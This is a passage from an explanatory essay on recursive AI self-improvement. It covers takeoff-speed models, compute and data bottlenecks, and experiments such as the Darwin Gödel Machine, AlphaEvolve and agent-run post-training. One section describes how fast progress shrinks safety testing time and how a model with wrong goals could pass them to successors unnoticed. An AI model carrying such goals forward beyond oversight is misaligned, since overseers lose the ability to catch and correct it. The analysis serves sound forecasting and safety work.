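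Eth and Davidson give an example in which AI has taken over all the research and software first doubles in one month. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even the second case is about a 30-fold improvement in a bit under a year. They estimate that this is roughly as fast as the best AI systems were improving in 2025, including the gains from more and better chips. A loop that slows down could therefore still bring a year of fast progress, starting from AI that can already do all of AI research.

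The return *r* also can't stay above 1 forever, because software on a fixed set of chips must have some physical limit, where *r* is zero. Eth and Davidson, like Chalmers, doubt that this limit is just above the human level. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI fully automates the research and people don't intervene. But their estimates come from years in which researchers also had increasing compute for experiments, so progress on fixed chips could be slower.

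### A loop through AI capabilities

These estimates are about a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could sustain itself now, while people still do much of the work. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms.

They describe each step by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability raises research effort by 0.3%, the efficiency gain raises research effort by 0.6%. With a return to research of 1, that extra effort eventually produces a further 0.6% gain in efficiency.

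The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

If the product is below 1, growth slows unless outside inputs, such as staff and chips, keep growing. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, growth speeds up even if outside inputs stay fixed. The earlier model is a special case in which doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. The second and third terms then multiply to 1, so growth speeds up if the return to research is above 1.

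Because the terms are multiplied, one low term can keep the product below 1 even when the other two are high. AI could get more capable very quickly and still not sustain the loop if the extra capability adds little to research. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the product to exceed 1.

### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues had usable estimates for two of the three terms, so they calculated how large the third would have to be.

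They set the return to research at 1. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and they assumed that research effort does too, because staff numbers at frontier companies and the supply of chips have both been growing at about that rate.

Cunningham and colleagues used 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with training compute. Models trained with twice as much compute have tended to score about 4.5 points higher. The researchers assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, since both let a company do twice as much useful training. The figure is 6.5 rather than 4.5 because they use natural logarithms, and 6.5 × ln 2 is about 4.5.

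The missing term, *x*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The condition becomes 1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so *x* must be more than about 0.15, meaning each additional point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, and at 15% per point that roughly doubles research effort, which is enough to sustain the loop.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

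To guess the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues looked at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI sped up engineers, and one trial found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported a roughly fourfold uplift. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. So *x* is about 0.09, which is below the threshold.

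The strength of the whole loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. That is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but it would still speed up progress considerably. A 1% gain in efficiency would eventually bring another 0.56%, which would bring another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If staff and chips keep growing steadily, efficiency therefore grows more than twice as fast in the long run as it would without the loop. METR's November estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is compatible with a loop of this strength.

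### How much the result depends on guesses

The least certain input is *x* itself, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. They think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and the increase in total research effort is smaller still because research also needs inputs other than labour. The uplift figure is also for Claude Mythos Preview, which is not the model at the end of the 16-point comparison.

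A July note from METR (2026) checks the fourfold figure in another way. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, and the value of the work is proportional to code output^0.5 × other output^0.5, then eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Over 16 points, this would make *x* about 0.065. The share of time is a guess, and METR notes that the extra code would be worth much less if researchers can't do much with it without speeding up their other work.

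Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate *x* from spending. It starts with how many extra copies of an AI researcher would be as useful as one more ECI point, which older estimates put at about 15% to 30% more copies. If a company divides its budget efficiently, *x* is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. At 30%, *x* would reach the threshold only if that share were more than half, and at 15% it would fall just short even if the share were 100%. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. This suggests that the loop is weaker than the fourfold uplift implies, but the estimates of how useful a better model is come from two studies with different tasks and generations of models.

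The return to research could also easily be higher than assumed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found estimates of yearly efficiency gains in pretraining ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Cunningham and colleagues used a threefold gain but also list a tenfold estimate for the whole process of making a model. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold for *x* falls to about 0.07. An uplift of 4 would then already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, while METR's 2.8 would fall just short.

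On the other hand, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster but efficiency is not improving any faster, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

Cunningham and colleagues regard the 6.5 as the best-measured term, but it assumes that better algorithms are as good as more compute. Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress has mostly helped very large training runs. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless the company buys more chips. Another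 explanation from Cunningham and colleagues is that researchers looked for methods that work on large runs because companies kept making the runs larger. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers or AI systems might look for different methods.

The calibration also leaves out a second loop. Cunningham and colleagues measure efficiency by the cost of *training* a model, but AI could also make models cheaper to *run*. A company could then run more AI researchers on the same chips, as in the model based on Jones's equation. This could push the total above 1 even if the loop through capabilities isn't strong enough alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this second loop is currently weak, because AI agents working on a small training program found the easy improvements quickly and then mostly ran out.

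### Why the loop may be getting stronger

Dividing the uplift evenly over 16 points hides any change in *x*, which Cunningham and colleagues expect has been rising. Neither GPT-1 nor GPT-2 was much use to AI researchers, so going from one to the other made little difference. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 made a much larger one. A model that can write one function saves a programmer a few minutes, but one that can also run the experiment, find the bug and try again can take over whole pieces of work.

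The most recent models may have passed the threshold even if the average is below it. Suppose that *x* was zero at the start of the 16 points and rose in a straight line. To produce a fourfold uplift by the end, it would have to reach about 0.17, above the threshold of 0.15. With METR's uplift of 2.8, it would end at 0.13, still below. Nobody knows whether the rise was a straight line. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

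Companies could find out much more than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much extra AI capability raises researchers' productivity. For example, a company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress. That would come much closer to measuring *x* than asking people how much faster they feel. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

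### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop only requires AI to get better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that feed back into algorithms "narrow" and those that matter for the wider economy "broad". Progress could accelerate in the narrow abilities alone.

AI might get very good at making training runs cheaper, because a program can check within hours whether a change worked. Each gain would help it find the next. The same AI might improve much more slowly at running a business or caring for patients, where good data are scarcer and it takes longer to learn whether a decision was right. Algorithmic efficiency would then improve faster and faster while most of the economy changed little.

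The model also has a condition for whether broad capabilities accelerate. Suppose the total feedback on algorithmic efficiency, including the effect of past ideas on new ones, is 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. Suppose also that each 1% rise in efficiency weakens its own effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows even as efficiency growth speeds up.

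The division is less clear in practice. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a narrow acceleration would also cover much of mathematics and programming, since a computer can check the answers there too. It could spread further, because an AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. This also makes the ECI harder to interpret, because AI may improve at easily scored tasks long before it improves at others.

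### Temporary growth spurts

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration can be met at one time and fail later, if the product falls back below 1. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely, because AI will help with some parts of training much more than others.

Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, 50 for each of two processes, and AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total to 55 units. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5, as Amdahl's law predicts. At first, a 1% saving on the second process lowers the total by about 0.5%. After the first tenfold improvement, it lowers the total by only about 0.09%. The loop gets weaker because the process AI can improve uses a shrinking share of the compute, even if AI keeps improving it as fast as before.

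Some parts of the work also have limited room for improvement. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If the kernels already use 50% of what the chip can do, better ones can at most double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making models run faster. Testing a new network structure takes more, so AI may help less there. Progress on the easily checked work could therefore speed up sharply for a while and then stall, unless AI also speeds up the part that limits the rest.

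## How fast a takeoff could be, and what could slow it

Whether AI progress meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't determine how fast a takeoff would be. Progress can keep speeding up and still be slow for years, and a one-time jump can bring large changes within months.

### Two measures of speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff, the rate at which a system's intelligence rises, as the skilled effort that goes into improving the system ("optimisation power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). If effort and difficulty both double, the pace stays the same. Jones's equation similarly divides research labour by the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

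Bostrom also sorted takeoffs by length. In the summary by AI Impacts, a project that collects research on the future of AI, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Most of the recent estimates would count as moderate on this scale.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that uses the world economy instead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a takeoff is slow by this test if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth, and doubling it in four years requires about 19%.

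Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI would greatly speed up growth before AI became powerful enough to double the economy in a year. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The term "slow takeoff" is misleading. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI can replace human workers and its output triples every year. If human output grows at 3% a year, total output rises by about 6% in the first year, then 11%, 24%, 53% and 101% in the next four. This takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test because total output more than doubles over the first four years, before it doubles in a single year. But AI output goes from about 1% of human output to almost three times human output in those five years.

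The economy may also be a late indicator. A company could use its best AI to build a much better one before other businesses have time to adopt either. That takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test, but we could only apply the test after it had happened.

### How many years of progress could fit into one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate how fast AI would improve through software alone once AI can do all of AI research. They guess that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes the gains from more and better chips.

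The estimate depends on how much research speeds up when AI first takes over, on the return to research, and on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. The limit is especially speculative. Davidson interviewed people about how much more efficient than a human brain AI could become, then had others review their guesses. He later agreed with a reader that the uncertainty is much wider than the simulations allowed, which would make very large explosions more likely.

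*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the size of the workforce instead. Its co-authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours. If one such run counts as a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate could be off by about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

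This assumes that AI as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, and that all the computing power now serving customers would be used to run it.

The workforce could then grow quickly without more chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply it by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They base the estimate on the price of running AI at a given level of capability, which has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A 100-fold increase would take about two years at the slowest rate and about eight months at the fastest. Better hardware accounts for part of the fall in price, so the increase would take longer on fixed chips.

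### Whether more researchers are enough

Counting researchers leaves out differences in skill. Tadepalli (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026) notes that under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model in which AI can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. In this model, efficiency gains let a company run more AI researchers, while capability gains let those researchers do a larger share of the tasks.

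Automating more research tasks can't replace running more AI researchers, or vice versa. Under Tadepalli's estimate of how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, a company whose AI can do half the tasks gets at most about six times as much research done as people could do alone, even with unlimited AI researchers. The limit rises to about 370 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks. But a company that automates more tasks without running more AI researchers only spreads the same computing power more thinly.

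An explosion requires gains in both capability and efficiency to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli measures each as a return that must exceed 1, and estimates 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), so either could easily be below 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. The result depended most on how fast efficiency improved. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

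The model leaves out the compute that companies need for experiments and training, so 49% is probably too high if compute for either runs short. Its results still suggest that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, as long as AI keeps taking them over quickly enough.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress would speed up after full automation if nothing else slowed it. They average estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling of software quality take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months.

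Most of this acceleration comes near the end. The first year has fewer than four doublings, compared with between two and three at a steady pace. But the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, and the equation reaches infinity less than two months after that.

The timing is also sensitive to λ. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which Jones's model rules out. With λ = 0.6 and the same return to research, reaching the tenfold pace takes about three years. But the calculation starts from today's pace, whereas a company that had just gained millions of capable researchers would probably speed up at once.

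### The time each generation takes

Jones's equation can reach infinity because it treats improvement as continuous. In practice, AI companies improve their systems in steps. Ord calls the time each pass through the feedback loop takes the *generation time*. It might be seconds for the software that surrounds a model, months for a better pretraining run, or decades for a new way of making chips.

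His main result, the "singularity theorem", says when growth in such a process can reach infinity by a finite date. Let Tₙ be the length of the *n*th trip around the loop and ΔAₙ the amount of capability it adds. Capability goes to infinity in finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

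The first condition allows infinitely many steps before a fixed date, and the second ensures that those steps add up to unlimited capability.

Suppose the first generation takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years, so capability reaches infinity in that time even if each generation adds only one unit. If the *n*th generation instead takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time grows without limit. Capability then never reaches infinity in finite time, even if every generation multiplies it by a larger factor than the one before.

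Growth also can't reach infinity if each AI generation takes some minimum time. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, so his default case is growth that accelerates without going to infinity. In one path he considers plausible, progress starts out exponential at the speed of human research. Growth speeds up as AI shortens the generations, then becomes exponential again at a much higher rate once they can't get any shorter. Finally, progress levels off near some ceiling, which might come from the chips, the training data or the limits of neural networks, well before AI reaches any limit on intelligence itself.

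None of this rules out a fast takeoff. If each generation is 50% more capable than the last and a company makes two a year, capability grows 2.25-fold a year. If AI shortens the time between generations to one month, but no further, capability grows about 130-fold a year.

A few months of measurements would not show which path AI was on. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is accelerating, but Ord shows that if the pattern continued, the quantity being measured would never reach infinity in finite time.

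Training time probably sets one lower limit on how long each generation takes. According to Chan and colleagues, a frontier training run can take three months or more. At that pace, a company that trained every model from scratch could produce no more than about four generations a year, however good its researchers were. The two-week doublings in the tenfold calculation would require some way around this limit.

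Eth and Davidson, in their Forethought report, think there may be ways around the time it takes to train a new model. A company can keep improving an existing model after pretraining, without starting again. Better algorithms also shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability, so doubling efficiency could cut a three-month run to six weeks. But a company usually wants its next model to be more capable, which would use up some of the time saved. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these methods can achieve.

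### Experiments that need chips

Researchers also have to run experiments to find out what is worth training. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more research labour could make up for a shortage of compute. If so, millions of AI researchers might need only a few experiments because they could plan them so well. Otherwise, they would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

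The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily a company can replace compute with labour. It can do so fairly easily when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, the scarcer of the two limits research. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how the mix of staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed as the relative prices of the two changed, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024.

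The model has two versions. In the first, research uses labour and raw compute. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending. This gives a σ of 2.58, meaning labour and compute are good substitutes.

In the second, research uses labour and experiments close in size to a frontier training run. Compute got cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, which suggests that staff couldn't replace them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

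The two versions differ on whether a useful experiment has to get larger as frontier models do. If it does, an explosion on a fixed supply of chips would require ideas to get *easier* to find as AI advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Better algorithms wouldn't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier models in the same proportion.

The data are not good enough to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of each company's training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. One-third looks low given the estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, but using the wrong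 ratio would not affect σ as long as the true ratio was constant.

The main reply to the pessimistic version is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at one-thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, researchers can run a thousand small tests with the compute for one full-size test. This fixed advantage doesn't remove the limit, but AI that kept getting better at predicting from small tests would keep pushing it back. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models. But some improvements barely show up in small models.

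### Progress that appears only at large scale

By one estimate, better algorithms made pretraining language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They removed well-known improvements from a small *transformer*, the kind of network behind today's language models, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding estimates from the research literature for other improvements still gave less than 100-fold.

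They found much of the rest by looking at how the gains change with scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older network design often used for language before transformers appeared in 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023, where the switch to transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training text added a factor of 3.7, and everything else about 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Measured in logarithms, so that gains that multiply can be added, the first two changes, which depend on the scale of training, contributed 88% of the total.

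Some past "algorithmic progress" may have come from spending more on compute, which matters for a takeoff on fixed chips. Suppose a company keeps using the same type of transformer but makes its training runs larger each year. Its efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but it doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Chan and colleagues accept that effects like this could make estimates of the return to research too high.

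The finding also weakens the case for small experiments. A method that would work very well in a frontier model might show little benefit in a small one, or even make it worse, so researchers might never try it at full size.

But the evidence requires a very long extrapolation, because the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. Gundlach and colleagues also stop at 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning, where much of the later progress has happened. A software explosion would start at a company that already has an enormous number of chips and uses the methods that work at that scale. The company would need new methods that work with the same chips, and the history of LSTMs is weak evidence of how many remain to be found.

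### Data, chips and power

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also find it hard to write useful training examples for AI that is better than they are. Companies have partly overcome these limits by using reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, including much of AI research. A data shortage is therefore more likely to slow progress in AI's broad capabilities than in the narrow ones used to improve AI.

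Chips limit the pace even when nobody is waiting for a new chip factory, because a company has to divide its chips between running AI researchers, carrying out their experiments and training the next model. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of chips for any of these uses as a separate possible bottleneck. A company that uses its chips to run ten times as many AI researchers has fewer left to test their ideas.

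Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. They estimated that if compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI projects for its own compute, AI that can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than if the earlier trend continued. Shortages of electricity or chips could cause a similar slowdown.

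This shows how much progress might depend on compute if the software loop stays weak. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input that matters for better algorithms, which rules out a software explosion from the start, so their result is not evidence that the loop will stay weak. They also used the trend from 2019 to 2025, when time horizons doubled every seven months. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. Unless compute growth sped up to match, the growth of time horizons is no longer strictly proportional to compute growth.

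### The slower loop through revenue and hardware

The stock of chips is fixed only in the short run. A company with better AI can earn more from customers and raise more from investors, then spend the money on chips. Better AI can also help engineers design those chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, which work through better software, better chip technology and building more chips.

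Together, these loops can sustain acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so by itself. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, each doubling of efficiency took about 11% longer than the last. If each doubling also earns the company enough to buy 23% more chips, research labour grows by a factor of about 2.5, because the company can run twice as many AI researchers on each chip and has more chips. Each doubling then takes about 2% less time than the one before.

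That example assumes the new chips arrive as soon as the company has the money, but building factories, power supplies and data centres takes years. A loop that depends on hardware could therefore keep accelerating for a long time without producing a takeoff within months.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek analysed these wider loops in a 2026 working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model, as Tadepalli describes it, treats AI as one sector in an economy where progress in one sector can help others. Better AI raises output, and a richer economy can invest more in chips and research, which leads to better AI. They find that an explosion is possible in principle if AI takes over both software and hardware research quickly enough, even when some tasks remain hard to automate. Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has the data to tell which tasks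 will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

A shortage of chips might only delay an acceleration. It would also make the acceleration easier for outsiders to see, because new factories and power stations are harder to hide than a better training algorithm.

### Less time to test, correct and decide

AI progress could be fast enough to cause trouble without being an explosion in the strict mathematical sense. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and never accelerates it again. Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade did before. By the end of a three-month safety test, the field would have made what used to be two and a half years' worth of progress, and the company might already have used the model being tested to build several successors.

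Mistakes would also be harder to correct. When each model is only a little more capable than the last, people can find a problem in one and fix it before it becomes dangerous in the next. Fast progress makes the jumps between models larger. If AI does most of the research, a model with the wrong goals could pass them on to its successors before anyone noticed.

AI could speed up safety research too. In cybersecurity, where attack and defence happen largely on computers, defenders may be able to keep pace with attackers. Chan and colleagues think defenders are less likely to keep up where protection depends on physical work. AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

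Faster research also doesn't speed up decisions about AI. Governments still have to learn what a company has built, argue about it and negotiate with one another. If research ran ten times faster, a company or country with a three-month lead would be ahead by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. It would have more to lose by stopping to test its models, and its rivals would have more reason to fear what it might do with them.

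## Experiments in which AI improves AI

The estimates so far depend on how much AI can add to AI research. Researchers have tested this by giving AI systems a program to improve, a model to train or a research question to answer. To interpret the results, we need to know what the AI could change, what stayed fixed and who judged the outcome. For example, an agent that rewrites its own tools still uses the same model.

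### Agents that rewrite their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the changes instead.

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent analyses the logs of its attempts at programming problems, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. The system picks high-scoring agents more often, but it also favours agents with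 few descendants, so that one bad change doesn't end a promising line.

The agents changed only the program around the model. In the main run, the model was always Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agents could not edit the rules for choosing among them. They were tested on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects with automatically tested answers. The first agent solved 20% of the problems and the best later one solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

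The new features were fairly ordinary. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing part of a file and for replacing a single piece of text. They also began making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best one. Part of the gain may come from the extra computing power that several attempts use. The best agent was about as good as the leading open-source agent that people had designed, but not as good as the leading proprietary ones.

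The gain carried over to other models and tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the best agent solved 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although the system had never used Polyglot to develop it.

To find out whether self-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes. The agents it produced got better at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is some evidence that a better coding agent is also better at improving coding agents, as recursive self-improvement requires. But every agent used the same model, and the researchers expect that model's abilities to limit how far the system can go. They left retraining the model to future work. A single run on SWE-bench already took about two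 weeks.

Later systems let the AI change more. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes one called Hyperagents, in which the AI can also edit the procedure that produces the changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. This makes sense if the aim is further improvement, because an agent with a mediocre score may still lead to very good ones.

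### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has made changes that Google uses in training its own models. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person writes the instructions and supplies the program to improve and an automatic scorer. Language models then propose edits, and the system runs the edited programs and keeps the best correct ones to build on in the next round.

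AlphaEvolve improved a kernel that multiplies large grids of numbers during the training of Google's Gemini models. The kernel splits each grid into smaller tiles, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to split them. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve beat the human experts' design using only measured running times, with no information about the hardware. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google Cloud.

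The two figures differ so much because the kernel took up only a small part of the training time, roughly a twentieth if a 23% speed-up saved 1% of the total. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

AlphaEvolve can use Gemini, so this is a real but weak loop in which a model helped make its successors cheaper to train. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed in their calibration, a 1% gain equals about three days of progress. AlphaEvolve's other gains include a better way of assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and a contribution to the design of the company's next AI chips. The figures for AlphaEvolve come from Google, which sells access to it.

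Google DeepMind (2026) reports a much larger gain at Klarna, a payments company, which used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Much of the difference is probably because Google's specialists had presumably already spent years optimizing Gemini's kernels, which left less room for improvement.

### Agents that run a training project

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents the larger job of improving a model with 30 billion adjustable numbers after its pretraining, a step called post-training. This normally takes a research team weeks of choosing data, starting runs, reading the results and deciding what to keep. People prepared the starting point and then left the agents alone until the final submission.

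In each of four rounds, eight identical agents received the same base model, data and training code, which people had checked in advance. One agent repeated the standard recipe to show how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data. Another agent then compared the results and rewrote the search instructions for the next round. It could not change the starting materials or the standing rules that people had written.

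The external test was the public leaderboard of a competition run by the chip company NVIDIA, in which models solve logic puzzles. The agents' model improved its score from 0.80 to 0.86 and ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The best human entry at the time scored 0.87.

Shi and colleagues are more interested in the last two rounds. The agents also had an internal test, which they could use without submitting anything. In the third round they raised the model's score on this test from 0.84 to 0.93, largely by training it on equation puzzles, where it looked weakest, but the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. For the fourth round, the supervising agent stopped asking for higher internal scores and asked for changes that might lower them but raise the leaderboard score. The internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to its final value of 0.86.

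Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system detected that its own measure had become misleading. The behaviour is useful, but the standing rules already made the leaderboard score decisive and treated a gap between the two scores as a warning sign. People had therefore told the system what to watch for, though not what it would find or how to respond.

The leaderboard is also not a fully independent test, because the agents looked up their scores after every round and used them to plan the next one. Chance may explain some of the last small gains, because the same recipe gives somewhat different results each time and the team has run the campaign only once.

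The experiment comes closer to automating a research project than to recursive self-improvement. The model being trained did not take over the research, and every round started from the same base, with only the lessons of earlier rounds carried forward. Shi and colleagues had first tried a design more like a human team, in which specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work. It failed because unnoticed variation accumulated along with the intended changes, and nobody could tell which change had helped. The later design worked partly because it prevented the agents from building directly on their earlier results. A true recursive loop can't avoid the problem this way, since each generation has to build on the last.

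The same system has completed training projects on models with 120 billion and 550 billion adjustable numbers, but there were no human results for comparison. Other researchers have automated post-training on much smaller models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports training a base model with 1.7 billion adjustable numbers to a code generation score close to the 68.9% of its maker's finished version.

### Whether the improver improves

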